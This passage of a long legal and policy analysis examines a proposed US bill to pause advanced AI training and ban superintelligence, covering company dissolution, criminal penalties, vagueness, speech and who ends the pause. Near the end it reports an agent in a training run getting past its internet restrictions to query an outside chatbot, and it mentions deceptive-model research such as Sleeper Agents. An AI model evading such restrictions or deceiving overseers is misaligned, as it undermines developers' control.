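Wojcicki's purchase shows how a founder can buy back the business of a failed company. AI developers could regroup even faster. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him. In 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the AI start-up Inflection and most of its staff, though Inflection continued to exist as a company. Microsoft reportedly paid it about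 $650 million, mainly to license its models.

California, where many AI companies have their offices, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If a court dissolved one of these companies, its engineers could legally be working together at another within days.

A company's name can also come back into use. Former Arthur Andersen partners founded a tax firm in 2002 that took the name Andersen Tax in 2014.

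A buyer of a company's property doesn't normally take on the company's liabilities. Courts make exceptions when the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the old company, with the same owners and managers, or when the sale was a way to escape debts. A founder could try to avoid the first exception by bringing in new investors and a new chief executive.

The operating charter offers better protection. After the pause, a new company would need the department's permission for advanced AI. The department could refuse if the executives responsible for the violation owned or ran the new company, and it could also ask where the company's code came from.

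Dissolution should aim to stop the old management from continuing the same project. Penalties for individuals, including any ban on working in the industry, could deal with others who were at fault. Preventing all the staff from working together again would be a mistake, because most would have done nothing wrong, some might have reported the violation, and many would know how to make models safer.

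### The case against dissolution, and the case for it

The most common objection is that dissolution punishes innocent people. A secret training run might involve 20 people at a company with thousands of employees, and suppliers would also lose money. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. If a court dissolved OpenAI partway through a contract that large, Oracle would join the ordinary creditors with an enormous claim, and its own lenders might lose money too.

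Law professors Mary Kreiner Ramirez and Steven Ramirez defend the sanction in *The Case for the Corporate Death Penalty* (2017), which discusses the large banks that paid fines for misconduct around the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that the fines also hurt innocent people, because shareholders paid them while the senior managers responsible kept their freedom and wealth. They would have preferred the government to prosecute those managers and break up the banks, which they regard as effectively a corporate death penalty.

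The Ramirezes' argument is convincing about shareholders, who chose to invest and can profit from a violation, but less so about employees and customers. The Ramirezes also wanted something closer to breaking up the banks than to closing every branch. Applied to AI, their reasoning better supports removing the management and splitting off the dangerous work than ending a whole conglomerate.

The restructuring of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows that a company that deserves to close can be replaced without ending its business. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and again in 2020. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a plan to replace it with a new company, Knoa Pharma, which would have a public purpose and no role for the family that had owned Purdue. Patients would still get their medicines. But the approval came after thousands of lawsuits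 and more than six years after Purdue filed for bankruptcy.

Dissolution is also hard to undo. Andersen won its appeal three years too late to save the firm. Courts could avoid repeating this by immediately suspending the company's AI work and appointing a receiver, but waiting to sell its property until the appeals are over. Because the company's chips would lose value during the delay, the appeals should have strict deadlines.

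Officials can also use a power to close organisations for political ends. James is a Democrat, and many NRA members saw her lawsuit as an attack on their views. In Texas the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, has tried to close Annunciation House, a Catholic charity that shelters migrants, and the state's Supreme Court allowed his case to proceed in May 2025. A president who disliked an AI company's politics might be tempted to use the department in the same way. This risk is a good reason to leave dissolution to a court and to require proof of a deliberate violation.

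Owners might also claim compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A company that loses property as punishment for a crime has little chance of winning such a claim. A developer that trained its model legally before the ban would have a better case, though still a difficult one. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol.

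A closer comparison is the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire much faster. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in, and received no payment. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, but it relied on an older law against machine guns that had already limited what people could own, and no such law exists for AI models. Congress could avoid years of litigation by paying developers something for models they had trained legally and surrendered on time, but not for models they had trained in secret.

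## Who could go to prison, and for what?

Under the US bill, companies could be dissolved and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. To convict someone, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant committed a forbidden act, had the required state of mind, and belonged to one of the groups that the prison term covers.

Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a Spanish technology report, gives the fullest press account of these conditions. It says the prison term would apply to decision-makers at authorised entities and to outsiders, if either recklessly broke certain provisions. Others who broke them would face the ten-year bar from the industry.

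### The forbidden act

The permanent bans on superintelligence and on systems with precursor characteristics reportedly cover developing, possessing and funding them. According to Teknofilo, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced AI system during the pause, and developers couldn't deploy one they had not yet released.

Teknofilo also reports an exception that would let developers modify an advanced system to remove a precursor characteristic or make the system inoperative. Without it, a developer might break the pause by obeying an order to remove a dangerous ability. But the exception may not cover training a replacement from scratch on filtered data, which is the best-tested way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

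The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* likewise reports that the prison term applies only to violations of "certain provisions" of the House bill, but doesn't list them. Presumably, people could go to prison for violating the bans or the pause, but not for every form filed late.

### Recklessness

American courts usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a company's safety team tells the chief executive that the next training run has a 30% chance of producing a model that can help design a pathogen. If she approves the run without any new precautions, a jury could easily find her reckless. If nobody warned her and she never thought of the danger, she wasn't reckless under this definition, though she may have been careless.

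The definition sets no fixed percentage. Jurors weigh the size of the danger against the reasons for taking the risk, so they might convict someone over a 1% chance of creating a superintelligence but not over a 1% chance of creating a slightly better hacking tool.

Because recklessness depends on what a person knew, an executive might avoid reading test results. Congress dealt with a similar problem in accounting after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The department could require a chief executive to certify, before each large training run, that she has read the latest evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

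### Attempt and circumvention

The penalties would also cover attempts to break or circumvent the bans and the pause. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so the bill has to criminalize these attempts explicitly.

An attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Recklessness isn't enough. If inspectors stopped the training run in the earlier example after 14 days, its 10,000 chips would have performed about 4.8×10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. The developer would not yet have trained an advanced AI system, so to convict it of an attempt, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant to continue. The settings of the training job would probably show this, because engineers normally choose the length of a run in advance.

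Circumvention is harder to define. If the limit is 10^25 operations, a developer that stops at 9.9×10^24 to stay under it is obeying the law, but one that splits a run of 2×10^25 among three shell companies and combines the results is evading it.

Banking law makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file on amounts above $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had done this, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew it was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. A sensible AI rule would similarly make it a crime to divide a single project to hide its size, and would leave developers free to train smaller models.

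### Who makes the decisions?

None of the press accounts gives a test for who counts as a decision-maker. Job titles would be a poor guide, because a "vice president" at one company may have far less control over training runs than a "head of research" at another. A better test would be whether the person had the power to start, stop or substantially change the project.

It is also unclear who would count as an outsider. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes penalties for "rogue actors", which suggests people working secretly outside the charter system. But if "authorised entities" means companies with an operating charter, as Teknofilo's wording suggests, there would be none during the pause. Every engineer at OpenAI or Google might then count as an outsider and no longer qualify for the milder penalty. Congress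 could prevent this by applying the rule for employees to all companies, with or without a charter.

### Four people and the pause

Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 3×10^25 operations during the pause, and its chief executive, research lead and one engineer all take part. Meanwhile, an independent developer downloads an open model that another company trained with 2×10^25 operations and fine-tunes it on a rented chip over a weekend.

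| Person | What the person did | Evidence of the state of mind | Likely maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approved the secret run | Signed a budget that gave its size | 20 years |
| Research lead | Designed the run and decided when to stop it | Wrote the plan | 20 years if she counts as a decision-maker |
| Engineer | Kept the chips working, on instructions | Knew the run's size from the job settings | Ten-year bar |
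| Independent developer | Fine-tuned the downloaded model | Read how much compute the original training took | 20 years |

The chief executive is the easiest to convict. Her lawyers might argue that she relied on advice that the project was legal, but that would be hard to believe if she had ordered staff to keep the project secret.

The research lead's penalty would depend on how a decision-maker is defined. If she could have stopped the run, she should probably count as one, even if the chief executive had approved it. If she had only recommended settings for someone else to approve, the ten-year bar would fit better.

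Following orders isn't normally a defence for the engineer. Federal law also treats an accomplice like the person who commits the crime, if the accomplice means to help and knows what the crime involves. Prosecutors might argue that the engineer could therefore get 20 years as well. He could reply that Congress would not have written a milder penalty for employees if prosecutors could so easily avoid it. The bill should settle the question, because almost everyone who works on a secret run helps in some way.

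The independent developer's weekend of work takes about 7×10^19 operations at the chip speed assumed earlier, roughly 1/290,000 of the original training. She has still fine-tuned an advanced AI system during the pause, and she works for no company. If she didn't know how much compute the original training took and had no reason to think about it, she wasn't reckless. If she did know, the law as reported would allow a longer sentence for her than for the engineer.

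Prosecutors would probably not charge her, but a criminal law shouldn't rely on their good sense. The exemption for small modifications, which would protect a hospital, could protect her too.

### The ten-year bar

Teknofilo reports that the industry bar would come with a review, possible exemptions for whistleblowers, and protection from retaliation. An engineer who reports an illegal run would then be much less likely to lose her career for admitting that she worked on it. The exemption should be automatic for anyone who reports promptly, because the mere possibility of one would do little to reassure a frightened employee.

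American drug law has a similar bar. The Food and Drug Administration must permanently exclude people convicted of certain felonies connected with drug approvals. They may not work in any capacity, even in the canteen, for a company that has an approved drug or is seeking approval for one.

This solves the problem of defining the industry, because the regulator has a list of the companies involved. An AI bar could likewise cover work at companies that hold or seek an operating charter. But the drug bar follows a conviction, while the reports on the US bill don't say what the department would have to prove before barring an engineer for a decade. It should at least have to prove that the engineer knew about the violation.

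### Is 20 years the penalty for building a nuclear weapon?

Sanders and Casar say the 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties "related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Several federal penalties might fit this description.

| Law | Conduct | Required state of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Taking part in developing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
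| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Producing nuclear material or running a reactor without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years; up to life if meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| 18 U.S.C. 831 | Unlawful dealings in nuclear material | Mostly intent | Up to 20 years; up to life in some cases involving death or serious injury |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping the weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state that sponsors terrorism | Wilfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
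| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Developing a biological weapon | Knowledge | Up to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 175c | Making or possessing the smallpox virus without authority | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Export Control Reform Act | Breaking export controls | Wilfulness | Up to 20 years |
| US bill | Breaking the bans or the pause | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors' comparison is accurate for someone who helps a terrorist group's nuclear programme or deals illegally in nuclear material, but not for someone who develops an atomic weapon in the United States, who would face at least 25 years. The proposed prison term is closest in length to the one for violating export controls.

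The smallpox law is also the closest to the permanent ban in how it treats good intentions. For most people, handling other dangerous germs is a serious crime only if they want a weapon or have no peaceful reason to keep the germ. But a private scientist who handles smallpox can't defend herself by saying that she wanted to cure the disease. Under the permanent ban, wanting to cure cancer would likewise be no defense for a developer that built a superintelligence.

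The best comparison for breaking the pause is running a nuclear reactor without a license. In both cases, the law allows an activity only with the government's permission. Unless the operator meant to harm the country or help a foreign one, the maximum sentence for running the reactor is ten years, half the maximum for breaking the pause.

The US bill differs most from these laws in the state of mind it requires. The main nuclear, biological and export offences require intent, knowledge or wilfulness, while the bill would allow a 20-year prison sentence for recklessness, even if nobody was hurt. By contrast, the federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter, which usually means killing someone through gross carelessness, is eight years.

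Supporters could answer that a reckless superintelligence project puts far more lives at risk than a reckless driver. That's a good reason to punish recklessness in such a project severely, but a weaker one for applying the same maximum sentence to a developer that recklessly misjudges the compute threshold, since many models just above it are already in use.

### Bans on biological research

Governments have banned scientific projects before, under threat of prison. The clearest case is reproductive cloning, creating a child with the same genes as another person. France allows up to 30 years in prison for it, and Australia up to 15. The US House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that set a maximum of ten years, but the Senate never passed them. Some states have their own bans, and Michigan's allows up to ten years.

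Britain's ban on human reproductive cloning shows how simple such a law can be. In November 2001 a court ruled that existing law didn't cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed an act within three weeks. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. A doctor can tell in advance whether a procedure would break this law, but an AI developer may not know whether a training run will produce a precursor characteristic until the run is well under way.

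No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, but it's hard to know how much of that is due to bans on human cloning. Cloning other animals causes many miscarriages and deformities, and few people could make money from a cloned baby. Superintelligence would attract far more investment.

When no law bans a specific act, prosecutors can sometimes use a more general one, as they did in China against the scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. China had guidelines against this but no law that made it a crime, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues, who received shorter terms, one of them suspended.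 The authorities barred all three for life from work in assisted reproduction.

China then made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime in its own right, punishable by up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research. His case supports banning a dangerous experiment by name before someone tries it. It also supports barring offenders from the relevant field, since a three-year sentence alone would have left him free to repeat the experiment.

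### Is the law too vague?

Ganglani objects that the US bill would jail people for building something that nobody can yet define. Under the Constitution, courts can strike down a criminal law if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide that for themselves.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the area. The Court found that employers would have to guess the rate, because wages varied and the area's borders were unclear.

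In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous convictions for violent crimes. That part covered any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court found it too uncertain because judges had to imagine an ordinary case of each crime and guess how dangerous it would be.

The disempowerment test in the US bill has a similar weakness. To decide whether a system "could" overthrow the government, a jury would have to imagine the attack, the government's response and the system's next move. What counts as self-modification is also unclear. For years, developers have used automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different training settings and keeps the best ones, and Ganglani points out that this is a weak form of self-improvement.

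The government would have several good replies. In *Johnson*, the Court said it was not questioning laws that apply words such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. A test of a real model is closer to that than to an imagined crime. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court also said that a business can fairly be expected to check the rules before it acts, and that a law is less likely to be vague if it requires a guilty state of mind. In that case it upheld an ordinance that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs.

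Drug law also shows that Congress can ban things that don't exist yet. Since 1986 federal law has covered new drugs that are "substantially similar" to banned ones. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said that requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge reduced any vagueness in that law. A recklessness requirement would do the same for the US bill, though to a lesser extent, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the defendant was aware of a risk.

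The compute threshold would almost certainly survive a constitutional challenge. Teknofilo and The Standard report that the head of the department would adjust it every year. Developers would have to check the current figure, but it would be clear once published. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the banned list, even though these additions affected who could go to prison.

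Someone who clearly broke the law also can't usually avoid conviction by arguing that it would be vague for someone else. A company that trained a model with 10^26 operations during the pause couldn't defend itself by arguing that "most domains" is unclear. A vagueness defence would be much stronger for the first developer accused of building a superintelligence. The department could weaken that defence by publishing tests and passing scores for each precursor characteristic before it prosecuted anyone, and by offering to tell developers in advance whether a planned project was legal.

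### Is training a model protected speech?

The First Amendment protects computer code to some extent. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The government can still regulate a program that is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did to DVDs, not the ideas it expressed. Courts generally uphold this kind of restriction if it serves an important purpose and doesn't limit much more speech than it needs to.

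Training a model looks more like unlocking a DVD than publishing an article. The government would be trying to stop a machine that could hack networks or help make weapons, whatever opinions its developer held. People don't read a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks, though a developer could argue that the weights are a form of expression. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to carry out scientific experiments.

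A researcher who published a paper on more efficient training would have a stronger speech defence. To stop publication, the government would have to overcome the strong presumption against censorship in advance. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Congress would therefore face much less legal risk if it banned training runs but not papers, even though new algorithms could make the compute threshold obsolete.

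### How often do executives face charges?

A 20-year maximum sentence has little effect if prosecutors charge only the company. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 companies that made deals with federal prosecutors between 2001 and 2014 to avoid conviction. He found that prosecutors had charged officers or employees at only 104 of them (34%), and that most of the people charged were not senior executives.

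Garrett's figures cover settlements, where the evidence against individuals may have been weak, so they don't show that two thirds of guilty executives escaped. But individuals do seem hard to convict. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the company agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. More broadly, federal white-collar prosecutions roughly halved in the decade to 2021, according to Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse.

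Large companies divide decisions among many people, so it's often unclear who knew what. An illegal training run should be easier to investigate because someone has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks and get approval from someone with a large budget.

American courts sometimes convict executives without proof that they knew about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, said that he had left the problem to his staff, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do either.

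The *Park* rule can lead to jail. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran an egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. They pleaded guilty under the same food law and received three months each, though the government did not claim they knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The rule wouldn't apply to the US bill's 20-year offence if prosecutors had to prove that each defendant was reckless. Congress could add a separate, lesser crime for a chief executive who failed to prevent an illegal run, punishable by a fine or a few months in jail. That would give executives a reason to supervise their staff and reserve the long sentences for people who knew of the risk and went ahead.

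Laws that threaten executives with prison can carry sentences that are too short or be too hard to use. After the 2010 explosion at a Massey Energy mine, a jury convicted the company's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break safety rules. The crime was only a misdemeanour, and he received the maximum sentence of one year. In 2013 Britain made it a crime for a senior banker to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years, but prosecutors don't appear to have used the law. They can use it only after a bank has failed, and they have to prove that one person's decision caused the failure.

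The US bill avoids the British problem because a developer can break the pause without causing any harm.

### Would safety researchers leave?

Safety researchers sometimes build dangerous models on purpose, as they did for *Sleeper Agents*. A model that deceives its overseers may have a precursor characteristic, so an experiment like this could become a crime. The reported exception for removing dangerous abilities might not cover the researchers, because they added the behaviour themselves.

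Even a careful scientist might prefer a field without the risk of prosecution. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the authorities that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Prosecutors charged him with lying about the vials and with dozens of other offences. The jury acquitted him of lying but convicted him of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit and of financial offences connected with his research contracts. He received two years in prison. Many scientists thought the case would frighten others out of the field.

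The wider evidence is more reassuring. The United States tightened its rules on dangerous germs after the anthrax attacks of 2001, with security checks and criminal penalties for unregistered possession. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied research on anthrax and Ebola and found that scientists published more papers after the change than before it. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research grants. The government had also greatly increased its funding, which probably kept many people in the field. An AI ban without new money for safety research might have a worse effect.

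Some people the law could affect support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two of the AI company employees who endorsed the US bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

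These endorsements show that the threat of prison hasn't put off everyone in the industry. They are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think, because people who dislike the bill had no reason to sign a statement in its favour. The signatories also endorsed the bill as a whole, so they may like the ban more than the penalties.

Congress could reduce the risk by copying the system for dangerous germs, which lets registered laboratories hold material that is illegal to hold elsewhere. An approved group could build a small deceptive model on isolated computers, report its work and then delete the model. The department's evaluators would need the same protection, since some of their tests deliberately restore abilities that the law forbids.

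## Who would decide when development may resume?

An executive could go to prison for training an advanced model during the pause, but the same work could be legal after the pause if her company had a charter. So it matters who ends the pause, and on what grounds.

Even after the pause ended, the department would still have to approve each company and each model. Superintelligence would also remain illegal. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that this ban would be written into statute, so Congress would have to act again to reverse it.

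### When the pause would end

The pause would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan. The sponsors' release, which Orlando Advocate reprints, instead requires the regulator to be "up and running" and to have established rules and model review processes. If ordinary turnover always left some posts empty, the department could be up and running but never fully staffed, and on a strict reading of Stan's version the pause would never end.

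Both versions of the condition concern the department, and neither requires models to become safer or scientists to understand them better. Whether it was safe to end the pause would therefore depend entirely on how good the rules were.

The accounts also don't say who would declare that the department had met the condition, though presumably the secretary would. A company that started development a day too early would be committing a crime, so the law should require the secretary to publish the date when development may resume in advance.

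Neither the sponsors nor the press accounts mention a deadline for any of this. The 360-day deadline in S. 2938 applies only to a recommendation to Congress, which is much easier to produce than a working department.

The accounts don't mention an appeal to the courts either, but general law would probably allow one. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a company challenge an agency's final decision in federal court, and lets a judge order an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires, and judges tend to give agencies more time when Congress has set no deadline. A company could perhaps get a court order requiring the department to finish its rules, but the court could not dictate their content.

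### The secretary and the advisory board

None of the accounts describes how the secretary would get the job. Under the Constitution, the president nominates the head of a cabinet department and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee. The president can dismiss a secretary at any time. Congress probably couldn't change that, because in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected an agency's sole head from dismissal.

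Roll Call reports that a new board would give the department scientific and technical advice. When Sanders introduced the bill, he said the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the safety rules, but his press release says only that they would advise the department. On these accounts, the board could not approve a model, veto its release or keep the pause in place.

Agencies sometimes overrule their advisers. In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of an outside expert committee told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the main trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good enough evidence that the drug worked. The other member was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June. Three committee members resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later discontinued the drug.

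A politician can also replace the advisers. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

A better model is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By law, the committee reviews every application to build or operate a nuclear power plant, and the commission must make the committee's report public. The commission can still disagree, but the public can see when it does. A reintroduced AI bill could give the board the same right to review each application, and give its members fixed terms so that a secretary couldn't dismiss them for unwelcome advice.

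### One training run, from enactment to release

Suppose a company is planning a training run of 2×10^25 operations when the bill becomes law. On the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, the run would take about 58 days and cost about $28 million. The table shows what the company would have to do before it could release the model.

| Step | What the company does | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waits | The president or the Senate, by leaving the department without a secretary; Congress, by withholding money; the department, by not finishing its rules; a court, by blocking them |
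| Operating charter | Applies for permission to build and sell advanced AI | The department |
| Pre-development plan | Describes the run before it starts | The department, probably |
| Training | Runs the chips for 58 days under monitoring | The department, by ordering changes or a shutdown |
| Release | Applies for final approval | The department |

It is unclear whether the department could reject a plan. Roll Call describes the approval before public deployment as "final", which suggests there is an earlier approval. If the department could only read the plan, it would know about the run but couldn't stop it until something went wrong. A useful plan would state the run's size, its data sources, and the test results that would lead the company to stop.

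The precursor ban would still apply to a company with a charter and an approved plan. Suppose the department's testers examine a checkpoint on day 29, when the run has reached 10^25 operations, and find that the model can help design a pathogen. The company would have to stop the run and remove the ability. To start again with filtered data, it would presumably need a new plan.

The last step, as Roll Call describes it, is approval for public deployment, so the company might be able to use the finished model internally while the department was still testing it, provided the model had no precursor characteristics. Developers already do some of their riskiest work with unreleased models, so a reintroduced bill should require approval for internal use too.

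Once the pause is over, the department makes every decision in the table. Courts would review its refusals more readily than its approvals. A company that the department refused could easily show a judge that it had lost money. People who thought the department had approved a dangerous model would find it much harder to get into court, because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". A small chance of a catastrophe would probably not qualify. The department would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit for refusing a model than for approving one. Nuclear law partly corrects this by letting people whose interests a reactor may affect ask the commission for a hearing. Congress could do the same for AI.

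The law should also settle what happens if the department doesn't answer. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government, but can usually go ahead after 30 days if officials haven't asked for more information or gone to court. The FDA's approach suits advanced AI better, because under the merger rule an overworked department could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. But the FDA's approach would give officials little reason to hurry. To address this, the FDA sets target review times, such as ten months for most standard applications, and charges companies fees to pay for reviewers.

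### The run that no longer needs approval

If the pause lasted two years, followed by four months for the charter, two for the plan, two for training and four for the final review, the company would release its model three years after the bill became law.

But the company might not have to wait. If algorithms improved at the slower rate used earlier, it could match its planned model after eight months with about 9.6×10^24 operations. That is below the threshold, so the pause, the charter and the approvals that follow wouldn't apply. After three years, an equally capable model would take about 7.4×10^23 operations. Efficiency might grow more slowly during a pause, because nobody could legally test new methods in the largest runs, but smaller experiments would continue.

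Adjusting the threshold each year could solve this problem, but the department would at first have no secretary to do it. The bill could set a lower threshold for each of the first few years, or authorize an existing agency to adjust the threshold until the secretary takes office.

### What a president could do

A president who opposed the pause could end it quickly with weak rules. Trump, who wants to encourage superintelligence, could nominate a secretary who agreed with him and would have the department adopt rules that already suit the industry. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A secretary could make that process compulsory, approve every model submitted, and call the result a set of clear rules. The sponsors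 want rules that ensure safe and secure development, but the secretary would be the first to judge whether these rules did.

A court could still strike down weak rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration hadn't properly explained why it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. But an agency can often satisfy a court by explaining a weak rule better, and somebody would first need standing to sue. Congress would do better to put the most important requirements in the bill, so that a president couldn't remove them by replacing the secretary. For example, the bill could prohibit the release of any model until a team independent of its developer has tested it for each precursor characteristic.

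A president who disliked the AI companies could instead keep the pause from ever ending, by not nominating a secretary or by proposing a budget too small for the department to fill its posts.

The Senate can cause the same delay. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would reject any nominee for director unless Congress changed how the bureau worked. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray without the Senate's consent in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013, three years after the law passed. If senators who opposed the US bill blocked the secretary, they would also keep the industry paused.

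An acting secretary might help, but it is unclear whether the federal law on acting officials covers a post that nobody has ever held. Leaving the post vacant would make the pause longer, and also weaker because nobody would lower the compute threshold.

A firm deadline would not fully solve this. If the pause ended automatically after two years, a president who opposed it could leave the department empty and wait, and a president who favoured it could also leave the department empty if the pause lasted until Congress voted to end it. As a compromise, the pause could continue past the deadline, but any company could ask a court to order the government to fill the posts and finish the rules. But courts can't make a president choose a particular secretary, so the order would work better for the rules than for the appointment.

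### Would politics decide who gets approval?

The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece written before the sponsors published the bill's text, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but argues that the department would have too much power, which officials could use to favour politically connected companies or promote an ideology. Because people increasingly get information through AI, the department would also influence what they read and learn by deciding which models may exist. The piece argues for leaving AI to the states instead, so that one captured regulator couldn't affect the whole country.

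Favouritism is a serious worry. Suppose two companies apply for charters in the same month, and one of them has recently criticised the president. The department could approve its rival in four months and keep asking the critic for more documents. It would never have to refuse the critic's application, so the critic would have no refusal to challenge while its rival gained a year's lead.

Leaving the decision to the states would do little to reduce the risks the bill addresses. A company could train its model in the most permissive state, and a model that escaped its developer's control there could attack computers in all the others. The states would be better able to handle local harms, such as a data centre's effect on electricity bills.

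Casar replies to critics that companies now decide for themselves how much risk to take, which, he told Roll Call, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for having a regulator, but a weaker one for putting the regulator under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Congress could instead create a commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members, no more than three from the same party. A president might also be able to dismiss commissioners, but would find it harder to pressure five people than one.

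Some protections would work in either kind of agency. The department could publish its tests in advance, decide applications in the order they arrive, and give written reasons for every delay. Career scientists could make the first decision on each model, and the secretary could be required to put any change on the public record. These protections would not stop a determined president, but they would give the company in the example some evidence to show a judge.

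### The companies' own pauses

AI developers paused some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

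OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. By mid-November, OpenAI had arranged for METR to study misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, so it had presumably resumed by then or was about to.

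These pauses are evidence against the 3 September claim by Sanders's Senate office that developers had done nothing to honour their promises. The companies paused voluntarily, despite losing time in a fierce race. They also did so within days of a problem, much sooner than a new department could have acted.

Each company decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. The incident on 20 September came just over three weeks after OpenAI lifted its August hold on its largest run. No outsider had checked whether its new safeguards were good enough. One incident doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, and the September run may have had nothing to do with the one it had held back.

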